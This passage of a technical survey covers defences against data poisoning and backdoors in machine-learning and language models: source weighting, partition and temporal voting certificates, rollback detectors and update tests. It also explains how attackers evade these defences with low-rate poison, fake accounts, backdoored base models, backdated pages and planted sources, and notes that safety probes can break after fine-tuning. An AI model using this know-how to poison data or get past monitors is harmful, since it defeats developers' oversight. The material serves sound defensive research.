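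The penalty can exclude a supplier entirely. Suppose three suppliers send $m$ records each, at distances of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30. The third supplier gets a little under a quarter of the weight when $\lambda/\sqrt m=1$, and none when $\lambda/\sqrt m=0.3$.

A careful attacker, meanwhile, may lose almost no weight. If a supplier's data matches the reference set except for a share $p$ of poison, then for errors between 0 and 1,

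$$\left|L_i(h)-L_{\text{ref}}(h)\right|=p\left|L_{\text{poison}}(h)-L_{\text{ref}}(h)\right|\le p$$

A supplier with 2% poison is therefore at a distance of at most 0.02, which is closer than the two honest suppliers, each at 0.05. The method protects against sources whose data is mostly bad, but not against a source that hides a backdoor in otherwise good data. Because the method sets the weight per record, a supplier can also gain influence by sending more records, so the developer still needs to cap each supplier's total influence.

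### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a guarantee for each individual answer. They split the training data into $k$ parts, train a separate model on each, and give the answer that gets the most votes. A hash of each record determines its part:

$$\text{part}=h(\text{record})\bmod k$$

The part a record is assigned to depends only on the record itself, so adding or removing one record doesn't move any others. The change therefore affects one part, one model and at most one vote.

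Suppose 100 models vote on an input, with 70 for class A, 20 for class B and 10 for other classes. In the worst case, every changed record moves a vote from A to B. After 24 changes the vote is 46 to 44, and after 25 it is 45 to 45. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so A survives 25 changes if it has the lower number and 24 if B does. In general, the number of safe changes is

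$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up has the lower number and 0 otherwise. Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. Editing a record counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, which may affect different parts. A certificate of 25 therefore covers 25 added records but only 12 edited ones.

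The developer can compute $r$ without knowing whether the data is poisoned. If an attacker inserted no more than $r$ of the records, the models would have given the same answer without them, even for an input that contains a trigger.

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, so guaranteeing an answer against 250 inserted documents would take at least 500 parts. Using more parts leaves less data for each model. The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. Its last column shows how many insertions or deletions the guarantee covers for at least half of the test images.

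| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

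On the harder tasks, adding parts made the accuracy and the guarantee worse, because weak models give different answers, which shrinks the winning margins. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting of this kind is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn from data as efficiently as possible. If the conjecture is right, large improvements will have to come from models that need less data.

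Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes. A single model was 52.5% accurate, compared with 35.9% for a vote of three models and 18.3% for a vote of 16. They suggest choosing the number of parts by training one model on a fraction of the data to see whether its accuracy is acceptable, which takes much less computation than training all the models. They also made each model narrower as the number of parts grew. Total training time then fell from 5.3 hours for the single model to 2.9 hours for 16 parts, but classifying the test images took about six times as long.

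The vote can help beyond the guarantee, because a real attack usually needs several poisoned records to change one model. With 16 parts, no guarantee can cover more than eight changes. Yet Wang and Feizi found that the vote cut the success rate of an attack using a one-pixel trigger in 1,281 training images from 67.4% to 0.4%, with one attempt per image. The vote did not help against a large, obvious patch in the same number of images, where the rate stayed at 99%, because every part held enough poisoned images to plant the backdoor.

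### Counting sources instead of records

A supplier who sends 10,000 poisoned records can defeat a guarantee that covers only 25 changed records. The developer can prevent this by putting all of a source's records in the same part, chosen by hashing the supplier's name or account number instead of the record. Each source then affects only one model. The derivation stays the same, but $r$ now counts sources. If the vote is 70 to 20, up to 25 sources (or 24, depending on the tie rule) can add, remove or rewrite any number of their own records without changing the answer.

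This works well for user feedback, which comes from thousands of accounts, but much less well for a developer with five suppliers. At most five parts would contain any data, so the vote could withstand at most two dishonest suppliers. Unusual honest sources are again at a disadvantage. If one supplier provides all the Swahili text, only one model learns Swahili, and the others outvote it.

The count is also only as good as the list of sources. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker can pose as many users. If an attacker opens $g$ accounts and the hash assigns them to parts at random, they reach on average

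$$k\left[1-\left(1-\frac1k\right)^g\right]$$

parts. With 100 parts, about 29 accounts are enough to reach 25. The developer should therefore treat accounts that share an owner, a payment method or a network as one source, along with suppliers that use the same subcontractor. Copied text causes a similar problem, because two honest sellers who copy the same poisoned web page give its author influence over two parts.

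Grouping sources by how similar their records look is riskier. An attacker could copy an honest supplier's text so that the developer puts both in the same group, which would move the honest supplier's data to another part. One dishonest source would then change several parts, contrary to the assumption behind the guarantee. Grouping by ownership and payment records is safer if outsiders can't manipulate those records.

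### Why a shared base model breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that each model depends only on its own part of the data. Developers rarely train language models this way, because splitting a pretraining corpus would leave every model much weaker. They are more likely to start all the models from one pretrained model and split only the fine-tuning data.

If that base model contains a backdoor, every fine-tuned copy may contain it too. With the trigger present, all 100 models could vote for the attacker's answer, and the formula would give that answer a certificate of 50, the highest possible. The certificate would be valid only for changes to the fine-tuning data, so a developer who reports one should name the stage it covers.

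Sharing improves accuracy a lot. In one version of Levine and Feizi's method, all the models use features learned from every training image, but each model is trained on only its own part of the labels. With 50 parts, this raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.2% to 90.9%. The guarantee then holds only against an attacker who can change labels but not images.

Smaller components that the models share can also let one record affect all of them. Levine and Feizi found that existing training code scaled images with constants computed from the whole training set, so one image could slightly affect every model. They corrected this by computing the constants separately for each part. A screen that clusters the whole dataset before the split causes the same problem, because one poisoned record can change which clean records the screen removes from other parts. A fixed rule applied to each record separately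 avoids this.

### Voting over periods of time

Limits on records or sources fail if an attacker can cheaply produce more of both. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi limit time instead. They give every record a date and describe an attack by two numbers:

$$\text{earliness}=t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{first}}+1,\qquad \text{duration}=t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}+1$$

Here $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the first and last records the attacker inserted or removed, and $t_{\text{end}}$ is the date data collection ends. Earliness is how long before the end of collection the attack began, and duration is how long the attack lasted.

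In their defence, the developer trains one new model each period, using only the last $n$ periods of data, and takes a vote among the latest $k$ models. An attack that began $\tau$ periods ago can have affected only the last $\tau$ models. The answer A is safe if the older models alone give it a large enough lead over every other answer B:

$$\text{votes}_{\text{old}}(A)\ge\text{votes}_{\text{old}}(B)+\tau+t$$

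where $t$ is again 1 if B wins ties and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose 20 of 24 monthly models vote for A and four of the oldest vote for B. If the attack began eight months ago, the 16 older models vote 12 to 4. The eight newer models could raise B's total to 12, which is a tie. A is therefore safe against an attack that began up to eight months ago, or seven if B wins ties. The number of poisoned records in those months makes no difference.

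If each model trains on $n$ periods of data, an attack lasting $\tau$ periods can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ models. With 12 months of training data per model, a one-month attack can affect 12 models. Shorter training windows therefore reduce the number of models a brief attack can affect.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. With one month of data per model and 24 votes, they certified a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. Clean accuracy was slightly below the 54.1% of a single model trained on the latest month. All the models used the same pretrained network to turn headlines into numbers, so the guarantee doesn't cover poison in that network.

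Voting over time also delays legitimate changes. If a fact changed last month, only one of the 24 models has learned it, and it may take a year for a majority to do so. In the headline data, a model trained on the latest month classified 59.0% of world news correctly, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the latest 12 months. For travel, the 12-month model did better, with 62.3% correct compared with 52.3%. The method is therefore better suited to stable subjects than to current events.

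Many operators continue training last month's model instead of training a new one from scratch. Poison from one month can then remain in every later model, which breaks the duration guarantee. The earliness guarantee still holds if the operator keeps the models saved before the attack began and includes them in the vote, because those models cannot contain the attacker's poison.

### Whether the dates can be trusted

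These guarantees assume that attackers can't date a record before their attack began or after it ended. Wang and Feizi suggest dating each record by the time a company's own system created it, its upload date on a third-party site, or the date the developer first saw it.

A date printed on a web page does not meet this standard, because the site's owner can write anything there. The age of a web address doesn't meet it either, because someone who buys a lapsed domain can put new content at an old address, as Carlini and colleagues showed. The safest choice is the date the developer first saw that exact content, so that an altered page counts as a new record. An insider might still change that date, but a signed, append-only log would make the change harder to hide.

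This method needs a history of when pages were collected. If a developer downloads ten years of web pages in one crawl, all the pages have the same first-seen date, and the vote cannot separate old poison from new. Even with a collection history, an attacker can defeat the method by posting poison steadily for longer than half the voting window.

### Certificates for generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partition voting from classifiers, which choose one answer from a short list, to language models, which write a sequence of tokens, each affecting the ones after it. The models vote on the first token, add the winner to the text, and then vote on the next.

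They define two guarantees. *Stability* means that the attacker cannot change the text at all. *Validity* means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text. The difference matters because many harmless answers can begin in different ways. Suppose 40 models begin an answer with one harmless word, 40 begin with another, and none begins with the harmful one. A single changed vote may decide between the two harmless words. But to make the harmful word win, the attacker has to take votes from both, and after $r$ changes the harmless words can have as few as $(80-r)/2$ each. The harmful word needs at least that many:

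$$r\ge\frac{80-r}{2}$$

The attacker therefore has to change at least 27 votes, or 28 if the harmful word loses ties.

Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on an agent that picks software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different valid tool. A certificate guarantees that an answer would not change, but the answer may still be wrong. By vote, the copies chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. A comparison with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples would be more useful, because it would show how much splitting the data reduces accuracy.

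Training and deploying all 500 models took less than two hours on one GPU. Running them one after another took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but not the extra computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

The guarantees for preference training were much weaker. With the DPO data split into 20 parts, the certificate can cover at most ten changed records. OLMo-1B's first token was certifiably stable for 94.6% of prompts against one changed record and 45.5% against nine. A two-round vote raised the second figure to 62.0%. For Gemma2-2B, the first token was certifiably stable against nine changes for only 9.6% of prompts with the ordinary vote.

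The paper reports that, for validity, over 90% of first tokens are safe against nine changes. This figure holds if the attacker has to affect many prompts with the same nine records. An attacker targeting one prompt doesn't have that constraint, and the certificates for individual prompts cover only 26–55%. Ghitu and Wicker also conclude that SFT is substantially more secure than DPO, but their SFT experiment used 500 parts and a different task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

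The vote did better against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a trigger made the model mention a chosen topic, then measured how much more often the topic appeared than in a clean model's answers. In the worst case, the increase was 48.9 percentage points for a single model and 5.7 for the vote of 20. The vote reduced the effect in all 24 comparisons. However, each of the 20 models trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so shorter training may explain some of the improvement.

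Ghitu and Wicker cite two other extensions from 2025. Bose and colleagues develop certificates against attackers who adapt to a stream, with applications to preference training, and He and colleagues certify language models against backdoors. According to Ghitu and Wicker, neither extension certifies generated text.

### What a developer can afford

| Method | What it limits | What the developer must trust | Main cost for a language model |
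|---|---|---|---|
| Caps and mixing | Each source's share and number of records | The record of who controls each source | Discarded data and delayed updates |
| Weighting by distance | Sources whose data is mostly unlike the reference set | The reference set | A comparison model for each source, and lost honest data |
| Partition and vote | Changed records, or dishonest sources | Everything the models share | One model per part for every response |
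| Voting over time | When an attack began or how long it lasted | The dates, and everything the models share | One model per period for every response |

Caps and mixing take little enough compute to use at every stage, including pretraining, though a developer may not know who wrote most of a web crawl. Weighting is plausible for a few suppliers of SFT or preference data if the developer uses small classifiers, rather than the language model, to compare them. The weights would then reflect only differences that those classifiers can detect, and the guarantee would not carry over to the language model.

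Partition voting is impractical for pretraining. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens into 100 parts would leave 59 billion for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model of about 3 billion parameters, and the developer would have to run 100 of these models for every response. For fine-tuning, training the models is manageable, but running them still takes a lot of compute. Partition voting may be worthwhile for a low-volume agent that can transfer money or delete files, where the models need to vote only on the risky action.

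Voting during training would take less computation. A developer could divide annotators among 20 reward models, have these models vote on which of two answers is better, and train a single language model on the results to respond to users. The certificate would cover each comparison but not the language model, because a few changed comparisons could still affect what it learns. Developers would therefore still have to check the trained language model.

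## Checking each model update and rolling back

A developer can also check the model itself after each update and undo the update if the model has changed in a suspicious way. Pawlak and colleagues propose this procedure for models that train on a sequence of tasks:

1. Save a checkpoint before training on the new batch.
2. Train on the batch.
3. Measure how the model changed.
4. Keep the new weights if the change looks normal. Otherwise restore the checkpoint, skip the batch and continue with the next one.

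The checkpoint should include everything the batch can alter, not just the weights. Hu and Duan also restore the statistics that EWC uses to decide which weights to protect. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, restore the optimizer's state, which carries information from recent training steps into the next ones. The rejected batch's examples also have to be removed from any replay store.

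Saving and restoring model checkpoints is routine. It is harder to choose a measurement that distinguishes the effects of poisoned data from those of ordinary learning, because every useful update also changes the model.

### Measuring how far the activations move

A network's activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Pawlak and colleagues' detector runs the new task's images through the model from before the update and the model from after it. It averages each layer's activations over the images and computes the distance between the two averages, $v_l$ for layer $l$. It then adds up these distances layer by layer to get a running total $c_l$, and measures the angle $\beta$ at which the total rises from the first layer to the last:

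$$\tan\beta=\frac{c_L-c_1}{L-1}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L}v_l$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Comparing angles is therefore the same as comparing the average change per layer, leaving out the first layer. The team observed a steeper rise for poisoned tasks, probably because the model has to change more to fit corrupted images that look unlike its earlier data.

To set the threshold, the developer picks an early task, assumes it is clean, and trains on it several times with different random seeds. The largest angle from these runs becomes the threshold $\alpha$, and any later task with $\beta>\alpha$ raises an alarm. The early task should have as many classes as the later ones, so the CIFAR-100 experiments used the second task instead of the much larger first one.

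With this threshold, the detector caught 80% of the tasks in which the attacker had corrupted every class and 60% of those with half the classes corrupted. Pawlak and colleagues report total accuracies of 92.3% and 86.2%, and write that 8% of the tasks were poisoned. If so, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 92% of the time, so this one would look almost useless judged by accuracy.

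But the published results fit a set of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, which is 31% poison rather than 8%. On that set, the detector would have passed 44 clean tasks and caught 16 poisoned ones, for an accuracy of 60 out of 65, or 92.3%. With half the classes corrupted, it would have caught 12 poisoned tasks, which gives 86.2%. Never raising an alarm would score only 69% on this set, so the detector is more useful than the stated mix suggests.

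Poison is probably much rarer than 31% in a real stream, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. The table compares four thresholds from the paper's appendix. The last two columns show the estimated share of alarms that would be correct if 8% of tasks were poisoned.

| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged | Caught, all classes corrupted | Caught, half corrupted | Alarms right, all corrupted | Alarms right, half corrupted |
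|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest angle | 2.2% | 80% | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| 90th percentile of angles | 2.2% | 85% | 70% | 77% | 73% |
| Largest angle minus interquartile range | 8.9% | 95% | 70% | 48% | 41% |
| 75th percentile of angles | 20.0% | 95% | 80% | 29% | 26% |

The 2.2% is one false alarm in 45 clean tasks, so the true rate could be as high as about 12%. At that rate, only 37% of alarms from the largest-angle threshold would be correct when every class is corrupted. The 90th percentile looks best, but some of its advantage may be luck because the team compared the thresholds on the same tasks it used to report the results.

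All the clean tasks were groups of ten classes from one dataset. A task with an unfamiliar kind of image might change the activations as much as poison does. The team tested only image corruptions, and a backdoor that affects a few inputs may barely change the averages.

### What a rollback saves

Skipping a task has its own cost, because the model never learns what the task would have taught it. Pawlak and colleagues' results for LwF on CIFAR-100 allow a rough estimate. Without poison, final accuracy averaged 48.8% over the six tasks and was 61.7% on the fourth. If the developer skipped the fourth task, its accuracy would be zero and the average would fall by

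$$\frac{61.7}{6}\approx10.3\text{ points}$$

to 38.5%. Training on the poisoned version left the average at 39.1% with every class corrupted and 39.9% with half of them corrupted. By this measure, rolling back and moving on is no better than accepting the poison. It does protect the earlier tasks, which would keep an accuracy of about 31% instead of 17% when every class is corrupted. The estimate assumes that the other tasks end up as they did in the clean run. They might do somewhat better, because the model would have fewer classes to confuse.

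Rollback is much more valuable if the developer then gets clean data for the same task, for example from a second supplier. With that data, the developer loses some time and money to a false alarm, rather than ten classes. The developer should therefore inspect the batch after an alarm and replace it if it is bad.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple condition for when updates that pass a test improve a model on average: the total gain from the useful updates must exceed the total loss from the harmful ones. The same reasoning shows when a test is better than accepting everything. Let $q$ be the share of updates that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the test catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. If a useful update gains $G$ on average and a harmful one loses $L$, the test pays when

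$$q\,r\,L>(1-q)\,f\,G$$

With 8% of tasks poisoned and every class corrupted, the largest-angle threshold is worth using if the loss from a harmful update, $L$, is more than about a third of the gain from a useful one, $G$. The 75th-percentile threshold is worth using only if $L$ is at least 2.4 times $G$. If only 1% of tasks are poisoned, even the largest-angle threshold requires $L$ to be at least about 2.75 times $G$. An operator whose model could cause serious harm may still prefer the stricter 75th-percentile threshold, since $L$ can be far larger than $G$.

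### Why a steady shift can look like honest change

Hu and Duan analyse mathematically when a defence can succeed. They consider only methods that penalise moving away from the previous weights, and they count a defence as successful if the model's error shrinks to the lowest possible level as the number of tasks $T$ grows. The table shows how the outcome depends on the attack.

| Poisoned tasks | Size of each change | Direction | Result |
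|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of the stream | Limited | Consistent shift | No guarantee |
| A fixed share of the stream | Grows at least as fast as $T$ | Shift or noise | No guarantee |
| A fixed number | Grows at least as fast as $T$ | Shift or noise | A check on each pair of updates works |
| A fixed share of the stream | Limited | Noise that averages to zero | A better-designed penalty speeds up learning |

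The proof for consistent shifts uses a model with a single weight, whose correct value is $w^*$. Each task's data suggests a value for the weight, and the update mixes this value with the old weight. The penalty determines the share $c_t$ of the old weight that the model keeps. If the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every task's data, the average error after $T$ tasks is

$$m_T=\Delta+(c_1c_2\cdots c_T)(m_0-\Delta)$$

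where $m_0$ is the error at the start. The developer can choose only the $c_t$. If their product shrinks to zero, the model forgets its starting point and settles at a distance $\Delta$ from the correct value. If the product stays above zero, the model keeps part of its starting error forever, even when nobody attacks.

The data in this example would look exactly the same if the correct value were $w^*+\Delta$ and everyone were honest, so a detector that examines only the stream cannot distinguish the two cases.

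Noise that averages to zero can still cause lasting error if it is large enough. Averaging over $T$ tasks reduces the variance of the noise by at most a factor of $T$, so the error never disappears if the attacker increases the variance in proportion to $T$.

The theorem shows that for some streams with frequent poisoning, no method of this family can guarantee success. Other streams may be easier to defend, and other kinds of defence may work. In the single-weight example, a trusted reference set from outside the stream would reveal the shift.

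The proof also assumes the attacker can poison every task. If the attacker could poison only 10% of tasks, the developer could estimate the weight separately from each task and take the median. With normally distributed noise and many tasks, the median would be off by at most about 0.14 standard deviations of the noise, however large the shift. This defence is closer to the voting methods in the previous section than to a penalty on movement.

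### Comparing two updates in a row

If the attacker poisons only a few tasks, the developer can try to find and reject them. The size of each update can be a misleading sign of poison, because a clean task can change the model as much as a poisoned one. Suppose a model with one weight moves halfway to the value each task suggests, and clean tasks suggest 1. If earlier poison has left the weight at 5, a clean task partly repairs the model by moving the weight down by 2, to 3. If the weight is at 1, a poisoned task that suggests 5 damages the model by moving the weight up by 2, also to 3.

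Hu and Duan solve this with task-to-task verification, which combines the last two updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels out. If $u_t=w_t-w_{t-1}$ is the update from task $t$, the score is

$$d_t=\left\|P_t\,u_t-Q_t\,u_{t-1}\right\|$$

The matrices $P_t$ and $Q_t$ depend on the penalty and on how steeply the error on each task changes with the weights. For a single weight that keeps a share $c$ of its old value, the formula becomes

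$$d_t=\left|\frac{u_t-c\,u_{t-1}}{1-c}\right|=|y_t-y_{t-1}|$$

where $y_t$ is the value that task $t$'s data suggests by itself. In the example, two clean tasks move the damaged model from 5 to 3 and then to 2, and the score is 0. When a poisoned task that suggests 5 follows a clean one that suggests 1, the score is 4. With many weights, the score covers only features that both tasks share, so it can miss a change in a feature that appears in just one of them.

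The system raises an alarm if the score is at least a set multiple of the average of recent scores. The experiments used 2.5 times the average of the last five. A high score means that two neighbouring tasks disagree, but it doesn't identify which one is poisoned, so the algorithm discards both updates and returns to $w_{t-2}$. It therefore loses one clean task for every isolated attack it catches.

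A detected attack can raise the rolling average enough to let a later attack through. Suppose five normal scores of 1 precede an attack that scores 8. If the 8 enters the average, the next threshold rises from 2.5 to 6, and an attack that scores 5 would pass. The published rule doesn't exclude scores that raised an alarm from the average, but an operator could.

Memory is a larger obstacle. For a model with $p$ weights, the method stores three $p \times p$ matrices and two sets of weights, a total of $3p^2+2p$ numbers. The linear classifier in one of the experiments has about 77,000 weights, which would require roughly 70 gigabytes at four bytes per number. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the full matrices are too large to store. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix reduces the total to about $5p$ numbers, or 70 gigabytes at two bytes per number. This is feasible, but the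 earlier history then cancels only approximately.

### The error bound and the experiments

For $K$ poisoned tasks among $T$, Hu and Duan prove that the squared error of the final weights is at most of the order

$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the accepted probability of at least one false alarm in a stream without attacks. The reasoning is roughly as follows. To avoid false alarms over a long stream, the threshold has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T/\epsilon}$, so an attack just below it can shift what one task suggests by about that much. Each task has about $1/T$ of the influence on the final weights. Together, $K$ undetected attacks move the weights by about $K/\sqrt{\epsilon T}$, and squaring this gives the bound.

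With ten poisoned tasks, $K^2/T$ is 1 for a stream of 100 tasks and 0.1 for a stream of 1,000. If the attacker keeps poisoning one task in ten, $K^2/T$ grows to 10 after 1,000 tasks, and the bound no longer gives any guarantee.

The proof assumes linear regression in which every task has the same correct weights and the attacker changes only the labels. It also uses a much higher threshold than the experiments, about 45 times the typical clean score for 100 tasks and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Hu and Duan derive a lower threshold for noise without extreme values, but the experiments use a different, simple rule of 2.5 times the recent average, so the bound does not apply to their results.

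Those experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each divided into 100 tasks of 500 images, with ten tasks poisoned. For CIFAR-100, a fixed pretrained network turned each image into 768 numbers, and training changed only a linear classifier on top of it. The attacker added 10 to each of those numbers. The CIFAR-10 experiment trained a small network from scratch. The score peaked at every attack, and the rule caught all ten in both experiments.

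On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the defence stayed close to accuracy in a run without attacks. Accuracy did not clearly reveal the attacks on this dataset, which is a good reason to examine the weights as well. Without the defence, EWC and iCaRL (a method that replays stored images) learned more slowly. iCaRL did better than EWC, which Hu and Duan attribute to its clean stored images.

These results show that the check can find large, isolated shifts, but they are weak evidence for harder cases. An operator could have noticed this attack without testing the model by tracking the average of each input, because all 768 averages rose by 10 at once. The attack also changed inputs, whereas the proof covers changes to labels. According to the appendix, the code returned to the checkpoint before the current task, so it discarded one update each time. The full rule discards two, so it would have discarded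 up to 20 of the 100 tasks to remove ten poisoned ones.

Rejecting poisoned tasks is impractical if nearly all tasks are poisoned. Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty to handle limited noise in every task. An attacker does the most harm by putting all the noise into the direction the weights respond to most strongly, so Hu and Duan increase the penalty in the most sensitive directions until several are equally vulnerable. In theory, the error falls in proportion to $1/T$ with either their penalty or the standard one, but theirs prevents a single sensitive direction from dominating. It also reduced the accuracy loss in a CIFAR-100 experiment with noise in every task.

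iCaRL did much worse than the penalty-based methods in that experiment. Hu and Duan attribute this to its lack of a penalty. Its stored images may also have been poisoned, since the attacker could reach every task.

### When the real data changes

Hu and Duan made their 100 tasks by splitting each dataset at random, so all the tasks had roughly the same mix of images. Their experiments therefore don't show how many false alarms the check raises when clean data changes. Their formula for the score includes the difference between the best weights for the two tasks, so a large change in clean data would also produce a peak.

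Researchers call such changes concept drift. In *real* drift, the correct answer for the same input changes, as when a new tax rule replaces an old one. In *virtual* drift, only the inputs change, for instance when users start asking about different products. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from data corruption, a fault that alters the inputs the model receives but not the relationship it should learn. A model should adapt to real drift but not to corruption, and a detector that measures only the error rate can fail to distinguish the two.

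An operator also has to decide what to compare new data with after a rollback. If the check uses only tasks that arrived after the change, neighbouring tasks agree again and the model adapts. The model then loses a few updates when the change is honest, but a supplier who keeps sending the same poison also gets it accepted. If the check keeps comparing new data with the last accepted task, it blocks the poison, but it also blocks an honest change until someone intervenes. As in the theorem, the check can't tell an honest change from repeated poison, so the operator needs outside evidence.

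Sadeghian and colleagues measured what caution costs on 13 data streams, eight of them real and five adapted from real ones. Their policy retrains only when it detects drift, has enough labels and sees the current model getting worse. It then tries the new model on part of the traffic, a practice called a canary release, and rolls back if the results are bad. If the evidence is too weak to retrain safely, it alerts a person. They scored each policy by

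$$U=\text{correct predictions}-C_rN_r-C_aN_a-C_bN_b$$

where $N_r$, $N_a$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and each $C$ is the cost of one.

When the score penalized retraining no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary from the policy, and with it the option to roll back, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. The policy even scored worse than simple retraining on a stream designed to show the value of rollback after corruption. When the penalty for retraining was higher, the policy scored better on four streams than periodic retraining, retraining at every detected drift and no response at all, but only within a certain range of penalties.

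These results are a reason not to roll back by default, but they concern accidental faults and count every wrong prediction as equally harmful. A backdoor may cause very few errors, each of which does serious harm. An operator should therefore estimate how much harm an error would do in the actual product before deciding that a check isn't worthwhile.

Labels often arrive late, which delays any test of accuracy. Sadeghian and colleagues' check for corruption uses only the inputs, so it can react at once. After a rollback for suspected corruption, their policy blocks retraining until the inputs look normal again or a time limit expires. After a rollback for an ordinary bad update, it allows retraining sooner if the current model is failing badly. In a follow-up experiment, the model resumed learning under these separate rules but not under a single fixed waiting period.

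### Accepting or rejecting updates to a language model

Metales and Grabenheinrich tested rollback on Qwen2.5-1.5B as it learned facts from a stream of claims, training it with LoRA on groups of 16 claims. The true claims were about invented people, and the false ones were about either invented people or facts the model already knew. After each group, they tested whether the model had become worse on up to 200 known facts unrelated to the claims. If it had, the system restored the previous weights.

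The threshold was based on the changes seen while learning from clean data. A simulated judge, which was right with a fixed probability, also screened each claim before training. For the results in the table, 30% of the new claims were false.

| Judge's accuracy | Rollbacks per run | False share of learned claims, with test | False share, without test | New facts learned, with test | New facts learned, without test |
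|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.0% | 22.2% | 46% | 60% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 10.2% | 9.8% | 63% | 71% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 79% | 80% |

The test reduced learning but hardly changed the share of false claims. A lie about one fact has little effect on unrelated facts, so the test could not identify which groups contained lies. Each rollback also discarded true claims along with false ones. An earlier version, without a threshold based on clean learning, rolled back more than half the groups even when there was no poison. A simpler rule that allowed only a small drop on the known facts rolled back 94 of 100 groups when half the claims were false.

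A test with questions close to the new claims might do better, but Metales and Grabenheinrich did not try one. Their result agrees with the pretraining experiments, in which a backdoored agent scored normally on ordinary benchmarks. A general regression test can still catch broad damage, but passing it is weak evidence that an update contains no targeted poison.

The team also tried to detect lies by how strongly they contradicted the original model, comparing the probability that model gave to a claim with the probability it gave to its own answer. This check held back 77% of lies about known facts, but also 75% of honest updates, meaning facts that had really changed in the experiment's world. It separated the two barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.53, where chance is 0.50) because both disagree with the model's old knowledge.

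Independent evidence helped to separate honest updates from lies. When the system accepted contradicting claims that a trusted source confirmed, the share of honest updates it learned rose from 24% to 62% with sources for half of the claims, and to 98% with sources for all of them. This works only if the attacker cannot write to the sources, so the inventory of who can write to each source matters here too. When the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, 65 of every 1,000 learned claims were false, compared with 41 when the system relied on the judge alone.

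Using a real language model as the judge did not solve the problem. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted only 30% of the genuine updates that came with a trusted source, even though it was told in the prompt that the source was correct. Such a judge blocks most false updates, but it also leaves the model being updated out of date.

### Choosing and maintaining the tests

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a rule that accepts an update only if there is evidence that it improves the model, rather than accepting any update that does no visible harm. The system compares the new and old models on held-out examples from the new data and counts the examples that only one of them gets right. If the new model gets eight of ten such examples right, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is about 5.5%, which is within the rule's 10% limit. Seven of ten would not pass. The new model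 may also lose at most 5 points of accuracy on stored old data. The system tests both a half-trained and a fully trained version, so the chance of accepting at least one useless update can be as high as 20%.

This rule reduces the number of pointless updates as well as damaging ones. Its weakness is that the new held-out data may be corrupted in the same way as the training data, as in the image experiments. The developer should therefore take at least part of the held-out data from another source. Even then, a backdoor could pass, because the rule measures only ordinary accuracy.

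As with screens for individual records, a second test helps only if it catches harmful updates that the first one accepts. If two independent tests each accept 20% of harmful updates, only 4% would pass both, by the formula in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*. If both tests accept the same harmful updates, the rate stays at 20%. A check on activations and a test on trusted old examples are more likely to miss different updates than two benchmarks of general knowledge are.

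The tests can become outdated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examined probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations to detect unsafe behaviour. Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights often made them unreliable. The activations usually still contained the signal, but the fixed probe no longer matched it. Pawlak and colleagues' threshold may have a similar weakness, since it comes from one early task and the model keeps changing. An operator should periodically recheck such thresholds on data that people have verified.

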